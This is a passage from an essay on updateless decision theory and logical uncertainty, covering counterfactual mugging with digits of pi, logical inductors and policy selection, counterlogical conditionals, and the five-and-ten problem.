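In Nesov's most extreme variant, the student has proved that Q is even, using a method that is wrong only once in a trillion times. Omega asks about cases in which the student had only an old calculator that is wrong once in ten times, and it displayed "odd". Nesov holds that updateless reasoning still recommends answering "odd", because it uses the probabilities from before the proof. By those probabilities, Q is odd in 90% of the cases where such a calculator displays "odd".

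This is much harder to accept than the original answer. In the original puzzle, a student who used their present credences and weighted each case properly was indifferent, because the calculator was equally reliable in both cases. Here the reliabilities differ. If Q is even, which is almost certain, the old calculator displays "odd" 10% of the time, and telling Omega "even" gets those sheets right. If Q is odd, which has a probability of one in a trillion, it displays "odd" 90% of the time, and telling Omega "odd" gets those sheets right. The expected gain from "even" is 0.1 × 100, or about 10, while the gain from "odd" is 0.9 × 100 divided by a trillion, which is about 100 billion times smaller.

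Nearly all the benefit of Nesov's policy comes from cases where Q is odd. To fill in the sheets in those cases, Omega has to work out what the student would have said after apparently proving that Q is even. A 99% reliable calculator will sometimes show a misleading "even", but a misleading proof would almost never occur. McAllister's procedure still gives an answer, because a policy has an action for every input, including inputs that never arrive. But it is strange to ignore a nearly perfect proof for the sake of cases in which the student would almost never have had it.

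If Omega copied answers only between cases with the same Q, the student should rely on the proof. Almost all the sheets in the old-calculator cases would then be right, compared with 90% if the student deferred to the calculator.

### Whether knowledge applies only where someone acquired it

The general lesson Nesov drew from this variant is that knowledge, even logical knowledge, seems to apply only to the event that produced it. That event is the set of all possible cases in which the student makes the same observation or completes the same proof. Nesov thought that a proof has the same limitation as a reading on a display, because no proof makes its user absolutely certain.

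One reply is that evidence has no effect on whether a necessary statement is true. If Q is even, it is even in every case, including those where a calculator displays "odd", where a prover runs out of time and where nobody has asked. Someone who knows that Q is even therefore knows that it is even in all of these cases.

The reply is correct about Q, and the possibility of error does not undermine it. If the student is wrong about Q, they are wrong about it in every case, so a 99% credence that Q is even is also a 99% credence that Q is even in the cases where the display was "odd". People often use knowledge this way. For example, a teacher with the answer key can say that a student would have lost a mark by trusting a faulty calculator, even if the student never used one.

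But the reply doesn't settle what to tell Omega. Someone writing instructions before seeing any display should write "put down whatever the calculator shows", and it would be foolish to add "but if it shows 'odd', put 'even'". Under updateless reasoning, the student should keep following the instructions they would have written then. This is a claim about how to choose, and it doesn't imply that the student knows nothing about the other cases, so Nesov's lesson seems too strong.

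It also can't hold for all logical knowledge. To compare the policies, the student has to know that 99 is greater than 50 and use this fact when assessing cases with either display. If the student doubted this too, they could give it a probability, but would need more arithmetic to work out what followed. Nesov accepted something close to this in discussion, and distinguished the conclusions an agent is uncertain about from the reasoning it simply carries out.

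A calculator's display is an observation of the result of a calculation, so it is hard to classify under a compromise that applies calculations everywhere but observations only where the agent made them. Suppose one student works out Q by hand and makes a mistake 1% of the time, while another uses the calculator. Both are 99% sure that Q is even. Under the compromise, the first student would tell Omega "even" and the second would tell it "odd", although their evidence is equally reliable and concerns the same number.

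## Whether to keep a bargain that depended on an unknown digit of pi

The student in the calculator puzzle loses nothing by reasoning updatelessly, because Omega writes the student's answer only on sheets in other cases. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov published in 2009, updateless reasoning costs the agent money.

Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100, offering nothing in return. Omega explains that it would have paid the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed heads and Omega had predicted that the agent would hand over $100 after tails. The agent knows that all this is true and that Omega will never come back.

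Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. If Omega's predictions are right with probability q, a payer expects ½ × q × $10,000 − $50 and a refuser expects ½ × (1 − q) × $10,000, so Omega only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time for payers to do better.

After the toss, an agent that conditionalizes on tails chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that was best by its earlier probabilities. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one reader points out that refusing need not mean breaking a plan. An agent that practises what philosophers call sophisticated choice foresees that it will refuse, so it never plans to pay. Dai replies that before the toss, such an agent would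 still turn itself into one that pays if it could.

### A digit in place of the coin

Nesov then replaced the toss with a logical coin, the 10,000th decimal of pi, which is an 8. Omega announces that the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent disposed to hand over the $100 when the digit was even. An agent that has not calculated the digit might give each parity a credence of one half, so being disposed to pay looks worth an expected $4,950, as it did with the toss. But the digit could not have been odd, so Omega could never have paid the $10,000.

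This makes it hard to say what Omega is predicting. Suppose it uses the next decimal, which is a 5. To decide whether to pay the agent, it needs to know what the agent would do if that digit were even, although an agent that checked would find a 5. Nesov suggested that Omega could edit a copy of the agent's program so that its test for oddness gives the wrong answer, then see whether the copy pays. Dai objected that the result depends on how Omega makes the edit, and that there is no right way to edit a program to fit an assumption like "1 is even".

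A version with two dates avoids this problem. On Monday, when nobody can compute the digit, Omega writes down its probability that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even. Omega doesn't have to imagine false arithmetic to do this, because it doesn't know the digit either. By Friday, everybody can compute the digit. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000 with the probability it wrote down, and if it is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. Suppose Omega would write 95% for an agent disposed to pay and 5% for one disposed to refuse. If odd and even are equally likely on Monday, being disposed to pay has an expected value of ½ × 0.95 × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,700, while being disposed to refuse has an expected value of ½ × 0.05 × $10,000 = $250. The agent still has to decide on Friday whether to hand over $100 when it can prove that the digit is even.

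### Paying with a proof in hand

Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives the main argument for paying:

1. An AI has to write a program that will face Omega's bargain. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI receives whatever the program wins or loses.
2. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when the digit is even.
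3. Writing a program that pays therefore amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An AI with a credence of one half in each parity should accept that bet, so it should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even.

An AI that will face the bargain itself is in the same position toward its later self. If it expects to refuse on Friday, it has a reason on Monday to rewrite itself. To avoid having such a reason, it would have to keep giving weight to the possibility that the digit is odd, even once the fact that the digit is even is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev finds this conclusion startling and asks whether it can be avoided.

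The argument is convincing about which program to write on Monday, but it is less clear whether it settles what to do on Friday. Slepnev agrees in the discussion that these may be different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating payment as a way of cooperating with one's past self, rather than as a requirement of rational choice. That gives an agent that values keeping to its earlier plans a reason to pay. An agent that cares only about money, and first hears of the bargain when it already has the proof, could reasonably ask why it should follow a plan it never made.

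### The impossible reward

The simplest objection is that no possible world ever contained the $10,000, whereas the coin could have landed heads.

But the agent could not have used this difference on Monday. If it faced 100 such bargains on different digits, half of them odd, and Omega predicted perfectly, a policy of paying would earn it 50 × $10,000 − 50 × $100 = $495,000. Once a coin has landed tails, the reward for heads is no longer available either. Someone who would pay after losing on the coin but not after losing on the digit has to explain why a reward that could have happened but didn't should count for more than one that could never have happened.

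As in the calculator puzzle, it is harder to say which earlier state of ignorance should count. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski uses the example of a bargain about whether a large number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use. Suppose Omega names an odd number with 1,000 digits. It pays $10,000 if the number is prime and asks for $100 if it is not. Paying is worthwhile if the number has more than about a 1% chance of being prime.

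| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Value of being disposed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the number is either prime or not | 50% | +$4,950 |
| How common primes of this size are | 0.087% | −$91 |
| Also that no prime below a million divides it | 1.07% | +$8 |
| Also that it has failed a round of the Miller–Rabin test | 0% | −$100 |

The agent's answer changes at every row, although each row adds only correct mathematics. An updateless agent has to choose which row to decide from, and if it chooses the last one, it will refuse to keep the bargain, like any other agent that knows the digit.

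How Omega picked the fact matters too. A reader imagines Omega saying that it would have paid if the second prime number were 4. If Omega looks for complicated false statements, an agent with a policy of paying gives money away. Demski answers that even a bargain that looks absurd could be worth keeping if Omega picked its statement by a process that was equally likely to produce a true one. This answer helps when the agent knows something about Omega's methods, but then much of the uncertainty is about Omega rather than arithmetic.

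### A plain bet on the same digit

Suppose Omega makes no predictions and just offers the agent a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The agent can calculate the digit before answering.

| Policy | Value in the plain bet | Value in Omega's bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet, or pay Omega, whatever a calculation shows | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate first, then decline the bet, or refuse Omega, if the digit is even | $5,000 | $0 |

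An updateless agent chooses the better policy in each column, so it calculates before betting. Good's theorem that free information never hurts in expectation applies to the bet but not to the bargain, because Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do with the information.

Demski calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside" because the agent accepts a loss in one case for a gain in another. He calls a problem "all-upside" if updateless reasoning benefits the agent in its actual situation, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. In that problem, a closed box contains a large prize if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box and leave a smaller prize beside it. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and work out whether the box is full. Taking both prizes then seems best, but the predictor can foresee this by general reasoning and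 leaves the box empty. If the agent decides to leave the smaller prize before it simulates the predictor, it finds the box full.

In all-upside problems, settling early is a good idea almost regardless of the agent's earlier probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, a mixed-upside problem, the value of paying depends entirely on the odds the agent gave to the winning case, and for a mathematical fact, those odds change as the agent thinks. Demski therefore expects that a theory could offer firm guarantees for all-upside problems but would need messier compromises for mixed-upside ones.

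### Choosing a policy early

A logical inductor's prices on an early day could serve as the agent's earlier probabilities. An agent that takes the best action by its latest prices will refuse Omega once those prices reflect the digit. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) counts this lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two obstacles.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) suggests running the inductor briefly, using its prices to choose a policy, and then running it for longer. The policy is a program that takes the later prices as input and returns an action. For example, an agent that has to act on day 1,000,000 might choose its policy using the prices from day 1,000. If the day 1,000 prices are sensible and traders cannot yet predict the digit, paying Omega has the higher expected value. The agent then pays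 even if the prices on day 1,000,000 indicate that the digit is nearly certain to be even. The same method handles Agent Simulates Predictor. It also lets the agent calculate before a plain bet, because "bet only if the later prices favour odd" is one of the available policies.

It is hard to decide when to stop running the logical inductor and choose a policy. The inductor's early prices can be nonsense, and a policy based on them may be terrible. If the agent waits too long, the prices will already reflect the digit, and the agent will choose to refuse. Stopping earlier lets the agent keep bargains about easier mathematical facts, but it also means waiting longer for good policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on when to stop.

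An agent whose early prices reflected how unreliable they were could avoid the worst early mistakes, because it would choose a policy of thinking longer before committing itself. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski reports that nobody has found early beliefs with the right properties. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) One reader of the 2017 proposal suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the stage that chooses the policy. Soto replied that more stages give more protection against learning too much but also give more power to the least informed stage. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because "too early" just means that the agent has not learned enough and "too late" means that it has learned too much.

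An agent may also be unable to tell whether it has stopped in time. A reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes an agent that searches only for short proofs and an Omega that can search for proofs of medium length. Only a long proof reveals the digit. Omega pays if the digit is odd and Omega can prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays".

The agent easily proves that paying would lose $100 in the even case and win $10,000 in the odd case. To assess refusing, it would have to prove that Omega would not reward a refuser. But if some medium-length proof showed that the digit was odd, Omega could prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" about any agent, because an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. The agent cannot rule this out with short proofs, so it pays only because it has no estimate of what refusing is worth. Demski answers that a logical inductor could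 learn from experience that digits of this kind are hard to compute, even without a proof. The reader accepts that this might work, but it remains unclear how long the inductor would need to run first.

### Inductors that receive no theorems

A different doubt comes from logical inductors that receive no theorems and learn about arithmetic by conditioning on arithmetical facts. Suppose such an inductor has run to its limit and conditions on a long initial stretch of the binary digits of pi, which makes it nearly certain of the more distant digits. Omega asks the inductor for $1 if a certain distant digit is 0. If the digit is 1, Omega pays the inductor $2, but only if Omega predicts that the inductor would have paid had the digit been 0.

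If the inductor is nearly certain that the digit is 0, a policy of paying is worth about −$1, so the inductor refuses. If it is nearly certain that the digit is 1, the policy costs almost nothing and brings in about $2, so the inductor adopts it. The inductor therefore seems to collect the reward whenever it is available, without ever paying when the reward is impossible.

This success depends on how Omega makes its prediction. When the digit is 1, Omega has to edit a copy of the agent so that the digit comes out as 0. But an inductor's traders calculate pi in many ways, some of them heavily disguised. If Omega misses most of these calculations, the copy still expects a 1, infers that it is in a false situation and pays. If Omega changes most of them, the copy believes that the digit is 0 and refuses. Two agents could therefore make the same choices in every real situation but receive different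 payments because their traders calculate pi differently. On this view, the bargain is unfair to the agent, and there is no impossible world for it to care about.

This is a good objection to an Omega that edits programs, but it doesn't affect the version with two dates, in which Omega makes its prediction before anyone can compute the digit. An inductor that has run to its limit would have known the digit on Monday. A real agent would not, and paying is the better policy given that agent's credences on Monday.

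### Soto's trade-off

Soto argues that no refinement will remove the conflict. If an agent's later actions depend on a fact, it can respond better in situations where that fact is useful, but it loses the benefits of acting in a way that suits cases where the fact is different. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't avoid this, because the decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, unless it had fixed the rule in advance, when it knew less.

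The conflict is worse with several agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but an opponent who foresees this will drive straight on. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other, and if both commit, they crash. Soto concludes that updateless agents with different earlier beliefs may fail to coordinate, however intelligent they are.

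Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on decision theory preceded Dai's, replied that updatelessness never requires an agent to stay ignorant. The agent can learn whatever it likes and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem is choosing how the agent's actions should depend on what it learns. The agent must make that choice using its earlier beliefs, and different beliefs lead to different choices, so Soto's trade-off remains even for an agent that never avoids information.

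Another reader proposed that an agent should update on its calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would pay if the bargain depended on a coin toss, but refuse if it depended on a digit of pi that the agent had calculated. The reader accepted that the agent would lose money in bargains about mathematics, but thought these would be rare, and valued the rule because it would never discourage clear thinking.

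The bargain seems to be a counterexample to that last claim. If the agent will refuse after calculating an even digit, then on Monday it expects $4,950 from staying ignorant and taking Omega's word, and nothing from calculating, so it has a reason not to calculate. It could remove that reason by committing itself to pay, but Soto points out that it would have to choose its commitments before it had thought much about them. Soto also doubts that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. Demski found the proposal appealing in 2019, when updatelessness still seemed right for empirical facts but no longer seemed to make sense for logical ones, but was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

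### How long old ignorance should count

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) imagines Omega returning every week with a bargain about the same coin or digit. If paying was right in the first week, the same calculation makes it right in every later week. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it has long known did not happen.

Demski thinks agents also need to learn what kind of world they are in, which relying on a fixed set of earlier probabilities can prevent. Suppose an agent once gave a probability of one half to living in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse bargains like Omega's. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse Omega on Earth forever, however much evidence it gets that the lizards don't exist. Demski considers a rule under which the agent chooses its policies using old beliefs but gradually replaces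 those beliefs with newer ones. The agent would eventually stop paying for the same digit, but could still keep a bargain about a fresh one.

The obvious objection is that an agent that expects to stop paying has a reason to rewrite itself now. Demski replies that the objection depends on trusting the earlier probabilities, and that an agent may reasonably be unsure which probabilities it should have started with. This is a fair answer for beliefs about lizards, but it is less convincing for a digit of pi, where one half was a sensible credence that the agent has no reason to regret.

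*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, turns this into a definite rule. For each hypothesis, the rule calculates how much better off a policy would leave the agent than updating would, if that hypothesis were true. It then chooses the policy with the largest product of these gains. An agent using this rule would refuse a single bargain about a digit, because paying leaves it worse off if the digit is even. But if Omega also offered a second bargain with the parities reversed, the agent would pay, because keeping both would earn it $10,000 − $100 = $9,900 whichever parity is correct. The rule has a weakness when there are two hypotheses such that any policy that does better under one does worse under the other. Every policy that does at least as well as updating under all hypotheses then has a product of zero, so the rule can't recommend such a policy even if it does better under some of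 them.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) suggests that the information the agent should use depends on how Omega makes its prediction. In the paper's example, Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias to decide whether to ask for $10 or pay $100, but first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Suppose these indicate a 95% chance that the agent will be asked to pay. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, paying has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. The bias is equally likely to favour either side, so always paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

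For the 1,000-digit number, this approach would let the agent use whatever facts about primes Omega holds fixed when making its prediction, which is better than picking a row of the table by intuition. Demski and colleagues have not yet extended the approach to mathematical facts, however, because they don't have a clear notion of what an agent observes when it calculates. Thinking for longer changes many beliefs at once, so they propose to treat the agent's whole list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence that states all of an inductor's probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has devised a modified inductor that assigns probabilities to such sentences, but the agent cannot yet use it to work out what would follow from adopting a given policy.

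## Reasoning from suppositions known to be logically false

An agent that pays Omega after calculating the digit does so because of what would have happened if the digit had been different. Its reason is a counterlogical, a conditional whose "if" part is logically or mathematically false. People seem to understand many such conditionals. A teacher might tell a class, "If the digit had been even, those of you who guessed 'even' would have got a mark," although the digit is necessarily odd. But the standard tools for reasoning from a supposition stop working once an agent has proved it false.

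Suppose the agent has proved from Peano's axioms that the digit is odd. If it then supposes that the digit is even, it can prove by explosion both that those who guessed "even" would have gained a mark and that they would have lost one.

Conditional probability fails too, because the agent would have to divide by its credence of 0 that the digit is even. Some theories treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by division, and can allow conditions with probability 0. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, shows that this does not help when the condition is true in no world under consideration. Such a condition entails both B and not-B, so each should have a conditional credence of 1, but the two credences should also add up to 1.

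A fallible agent might keep a credence of 1% that the digit is even, so that conditioning on it doesn't require dividing by zero. But if this agent supposes that the digit is even, it should conclude that its proof contains a mistake. This supposition is indicative, like the one about misreading the calculator, whereas the teacher's was subjunctive.

### Whether all counterlogicals are true

In Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it is true whatever B is. Philosophers call this view vacuism.

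Daniel Nolan's best-known example against vacuism concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. This is impossible. Vacuism implies both that sick children in the Andes would have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded and that they would not have cared. Most people think that only the second claim is true.

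Williamson defends vacuism partly with an argument of Lewis's:

1. If A were true, A would be true.
2. Whatever follows logically from something that would be true would also be true.
3. Everything follows logically from a contradiction.
4. So if a contradiction were true, anything at all would be true.

Nolan and others reject the second step. They add impossible worlds, like those used to model ignorance of logic, and look at the closest ones in which the supposition is true. Some counterlogicals are then false, because these worlds need not contain everything that follows from what is true in them. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, give a theory of this type that keeps the second step for suppositions that are possible. They think it is false that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining.

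Williamson's best argument comes from mathematical proofs. To show that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest, and let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because dividing it by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. But it would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Mathematicians accept both conditionals and conclude that p cannot be the largest prime. They do not check which impossible worlds are closest, and if impossible worlds need not respect logical consequ

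ence, it is unclear why either conditional should be true.

Berto and colleagues reply that the context determines which facts we hold fixed. In a proof, we hold fixed the ordinary facts about addition and multiplication, so both conditionals are true. In a discussion of whether there are only finitely many numbers, we would no longer hold fixed that every number has a successor, and we might say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime. This reply lets them accept the proof, but it leaves a counterlogical without a definite truth value until someone chooses what to hold fixed.

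The best evidence that some counterlogicals are false also comes from mathematics. No program can decide which sentences of first-order logic are logical truths, which programs eventually stop, or which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, considers what would follow if a program could decide which sentences of first-order logic are logical truths. Experts hold that a program could then also decide which programs stop, but not that one could decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. They justify this with an imaginary machine that can look up the correct answer to any question about logical truth. The machine can use those answers to work out which programs stop, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true.

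Jenny argues that counterfactuals like these define what it means for one problem to reduce to another. If they were all true, every unsolvable problem would reduce to every other, and a branch of mathematics would have nothing to study. A vacuist can answer that the theorems about machines with stored answers are ordinary mathematics and remain true whatever we think about counterfactuals. Jenny thinks those machines are only a model of an informal idea, which is counterfactual. This view fits how textbooks introduce the subject, though the theorems don't seem to need it.

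Vacuists also have to explain why some counterlogicals seem false. Williamson attributes this to a habit that is usually reliable. We suppose the "if" part, judge the rest on that supposition, and reject whatever conflicts with our judgment. We accept that the children would not have cared, so we reject the claim that they would have. Berto and colleagues reply that people don't always do this. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". If the ending is changed to "it would be Tuesday" or "it would not be Tuesday", both sentences seem false.

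Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, finds that the habit would also undermine Williamson's account of how we recognise necessary truths. On that account, "7 is prime" is necessary if 7 would be prime whatever else were true. To judge it necessary, we must therefore accept that if 7 were not prime, it would be prime. But the habit makes us reject this, because we accept that if 7 were not prime, it would not be prime. We would then judge every necessary truth to be contingent, which we don't. Torza suggests that we reject conflicting claims only when the supposition is consistent. This suggestion is compatible with vacuism, so it doesn't settle the dispute. But if it is right, Williamson can explain the verdict about Hobbes only if people overlook the impossibility of squaring the circle.

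### Which impossible world is closest

Suppose a student answers 11 when asked what 5 + 7 is. If 5 + 7 were 13, it seems the answer would still be wrong, since 11 is not 13. Williamson objects that 12 would then equal 13, and subtracting 1 from both sides twelve times would give 0 = 1, so a student with no right answers would have one. Berto and colleagues reply that this argument keeps the rules of subtraction, and that there is usually no reason to keep them once we suppose that 5 + 7 is 13.

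Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno propose a measure of closeness that starts by counting how many sentences in each impossible world conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson doubts that counting will work when the worlds contain infinitely many sentences. Berto and colleagues require every possible world to be closer to ours than any impossible one, which protects ordinary counterfactuals but doesn't rank the impossible worlds among themselves. Jenny can take a ranking from the mathematics of computability, but most counterlogicals have no theory that supplies one.

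When we suppose something logically false, we have little basis for choosing which other facts to keep. Suppose that a certain digit of pi and the next one are both odd, so they have the same parity. If we then imagine that the first is even, we can keep the fact that the next is odd or the fact that their parities match, but not both. With two coins on a table, we would keep the second coin as it was, because turning over one coin doesn't turn over the other. Neither digit causes the other either, but both follow from the definition of pi. That definition rules out both alternatives, so it gives no reason to prefer keeping the next digit, though doing so may seem more natural.

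Vacuism could be correct about the English word "if" and still not help someone make a decision. It implies that if an option is impossible, "taking it would bring $10" and "taking it would bring nothing" are both true.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows its own program can face this difficulty in any choice. Its program and its situation together determine what it will do, so all but one of its options are logically impossible, and it may be able to prove which ones.

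Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. The program spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get $x, and if I take the ten, I get $y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, the agent takes the five. Otherwise the agent takes the ten.

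This agent might not take the ten, although it seems that it must. Its "if" is that of classical logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Martin Löb also proved in 1955 that if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof.
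2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five and gets $5. The first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get $0" is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The axioms can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 use only facts about the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the five.

Every sentence the agent has proved is true, so further thought won't reveal a mistake. "If I take the ten, I get $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. A person who knows they will take the ten may also have strange ideas about taking the five, such as that they would have to be blind to do it, but this does no harm because the five is the worse option.

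Benja Fallenstein first raised the problem. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* then described a concrete case, in which a malicious program gives the agent a misleading but valid proof.

Some agents that search for proofs avoid this mistake. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that can find out whether any given sentence is provable, and that test possible payoffs for each action in a known order. If the agent first tests whether the five brings $5 and whether the ten brings $0, it takes the five. If its first test for the ten is instead whether it brings $10, it takes the ten. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the search order, which should be irrelevant.

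Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent avoids the problem if it aims only for a fixed sum. Suppose it takes a bill only after proving that taking it brings at least $7. It then relies on a conditional about what it actually does, so the conditional can't be true merely because its first part is false. But someone has to pick the $7 in advance. An agent that instead takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better has to compare the two, and can go wrong in the same way.

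### Keeping every option open

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair called playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some option. If it can, it takes that option immediately. If the axioms prove only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because its response would make the proved sentence false. It therefore can't prove that the ten is worthless by first proving that it won't take the ten.

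Benson-Tilsen shows that, for the agents in that study, only a search order with this effect guarantees the best payoff. The drawback is that the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite itself.

A more general proposal allows an agent to reason only from suppositions that it has not yet refuted. An agent that hasn't factored 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 7 doesn't divide it. Once the agent finds that 3,871 is 7 × 553, it can no longer suppose this. The proposal is much like conditioning on personally possible worlds, and it works well for an agent that is still uncertain. But it doesn't settle the question about the digit once the proof is done, and it makes the teacher's remark improper as soon as the class knows the digit.

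The rule also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem by itself. When the agent finds its proof of P, it may not yet have proved that it won't take the ten, in which case it can still suppose that it takes either bill. The rule determines which suppositions the agent may use, but not what follows from them. Nesov's repair goes further by ensuring that no proof can rule out an option before the agent chooses.

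An agent that is uncertain about its own hardware can also treat every option as possible, but the resulting probabilities may be useless. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it supposes that it goes right, it should therefore expect other trouble as well. If it goes left for that reason, it may never learn that the right path is better.

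Logical inductors have a similar weakness. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that a trader can keep betting that an action would turn out badly without losing money, as long as the agent never takes that action. One remedy is to have the agent try each option occasionally, at times it can't predict, but it then learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a job applicant whose interviewer can foresee the applicant's normal behaviour but not a random theft. A random theft might benefit the applicant, even though the interviewer would reject an applicant who was predictably disposed to steal.

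### Short proofs and physical processes

Another idea is to judge a conditional by the length of its proof. A genuine consequence of taking the ten should have a short proof, while a misleading one requires proving that the agent won't take the ten, which might take many steps. In the simplest version of the problem, an agent that tries short proofs first does take the ten. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can also be short, and that they hardly get longer when the agent's situation becomes harder to predict. Limiting the length of the agent's proofs is not enough to block Löb's theorem either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited resources.

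*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where the shorter proof supports the wrong conditional. The case can be pictured as a button that pays $10 if Peano's axioms are consistent and nothing if they are not. Not pressing the button pays $5. The agent presses the button only if it can prove "if I press, I get $10".

1. Suppose the agent presses the button. Then it has proved "if I press, I get $10".
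2. The axioms can also prove that it pressed, since they can verify any run of a program that stops. So they prove that it gets $10.
3. The button pays $10 only if the axioms are consistent. So the axioms prove their own consistency.
4. By a theorem of Gödel's, only inconsistent axioms can do that. So the axioms are inconsistent, and the button pays nothing.

This is a short proof of "if I press, I get $0". But the axioms are consistent, as far as anyone knows, so pressing the button would presumably have paid $10. In a second version, the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length. The axioms then also prove "if I press, I get $10", because running the agent shows that it doesn't press. But every proof of that conditional is longer than the agent's limit, so preferring short proofs favours the wrong conditional.

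The agent could instead replace the impossible supposition with a possible one about the physical process that used the fact. It would ask what would have happened if the computer that calculated the digit had printed "even", rather than if the digit had been even. Computers can misprint, so this supposition is true in some possible worlds, and ordinary probabilities apply.

This works when only one process matters. But suppose two computers each calculate the digit, and a prize depends on both printing "even". Both would have printed "even" if the digit had been even, but if the first computer had misprinted, the second would still have printed "odd". The agent could suppose that both misprinted, but it would first have to work out which processes depend on the digit, which is part of what it wanted to learn from the counterlogical. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself has the same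 problem, because supposing that its own arm had moved differently leaves the copy's choice unchanged.

Benson-Tilsen mentions a similar way to avoid the five-and-ten problem. The agent can look for proofs about programs in general, such as "any program that takes the ten gets $10". Some programs do take the ten, so this statement can't be true merely because no program meets its condition. The method gives the right answer when payoffs depend only on the action. But an agent that reasons only about other programs can't use the consequences of its own choice to recognise copies of itself.

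### Probabilities that tolerate contradictions

Explosion causes much of the trouble, so a natural response is to try a logic without it. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) builds probabilities on a logic in which information can support a sentence, its negation, both or neither. In this logic, asserting a sentence means there is evidence for it, and asserting its negation means there is evidence against it.

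Suppose an agent consults several unreliable programs about whether a digit is odd, and divides its credence as follows.

| What the programs report | Weight |
|---|---|
| Only that the digit is odd | 0.5 |
| Only that it is not odd | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The agent's credence in "odd" is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and its credence in "not odd" is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. These add up to more than 1 because the reports overlap. The usual rule for "or" still holds, so the credence in "odd or not odd" is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.9. A credence of 0.2 in the contradiction does not require a credence of at least 0.2 in everything else. The agent can even conditionalize on the contradiction, because it would divide by 0.2, not 0.

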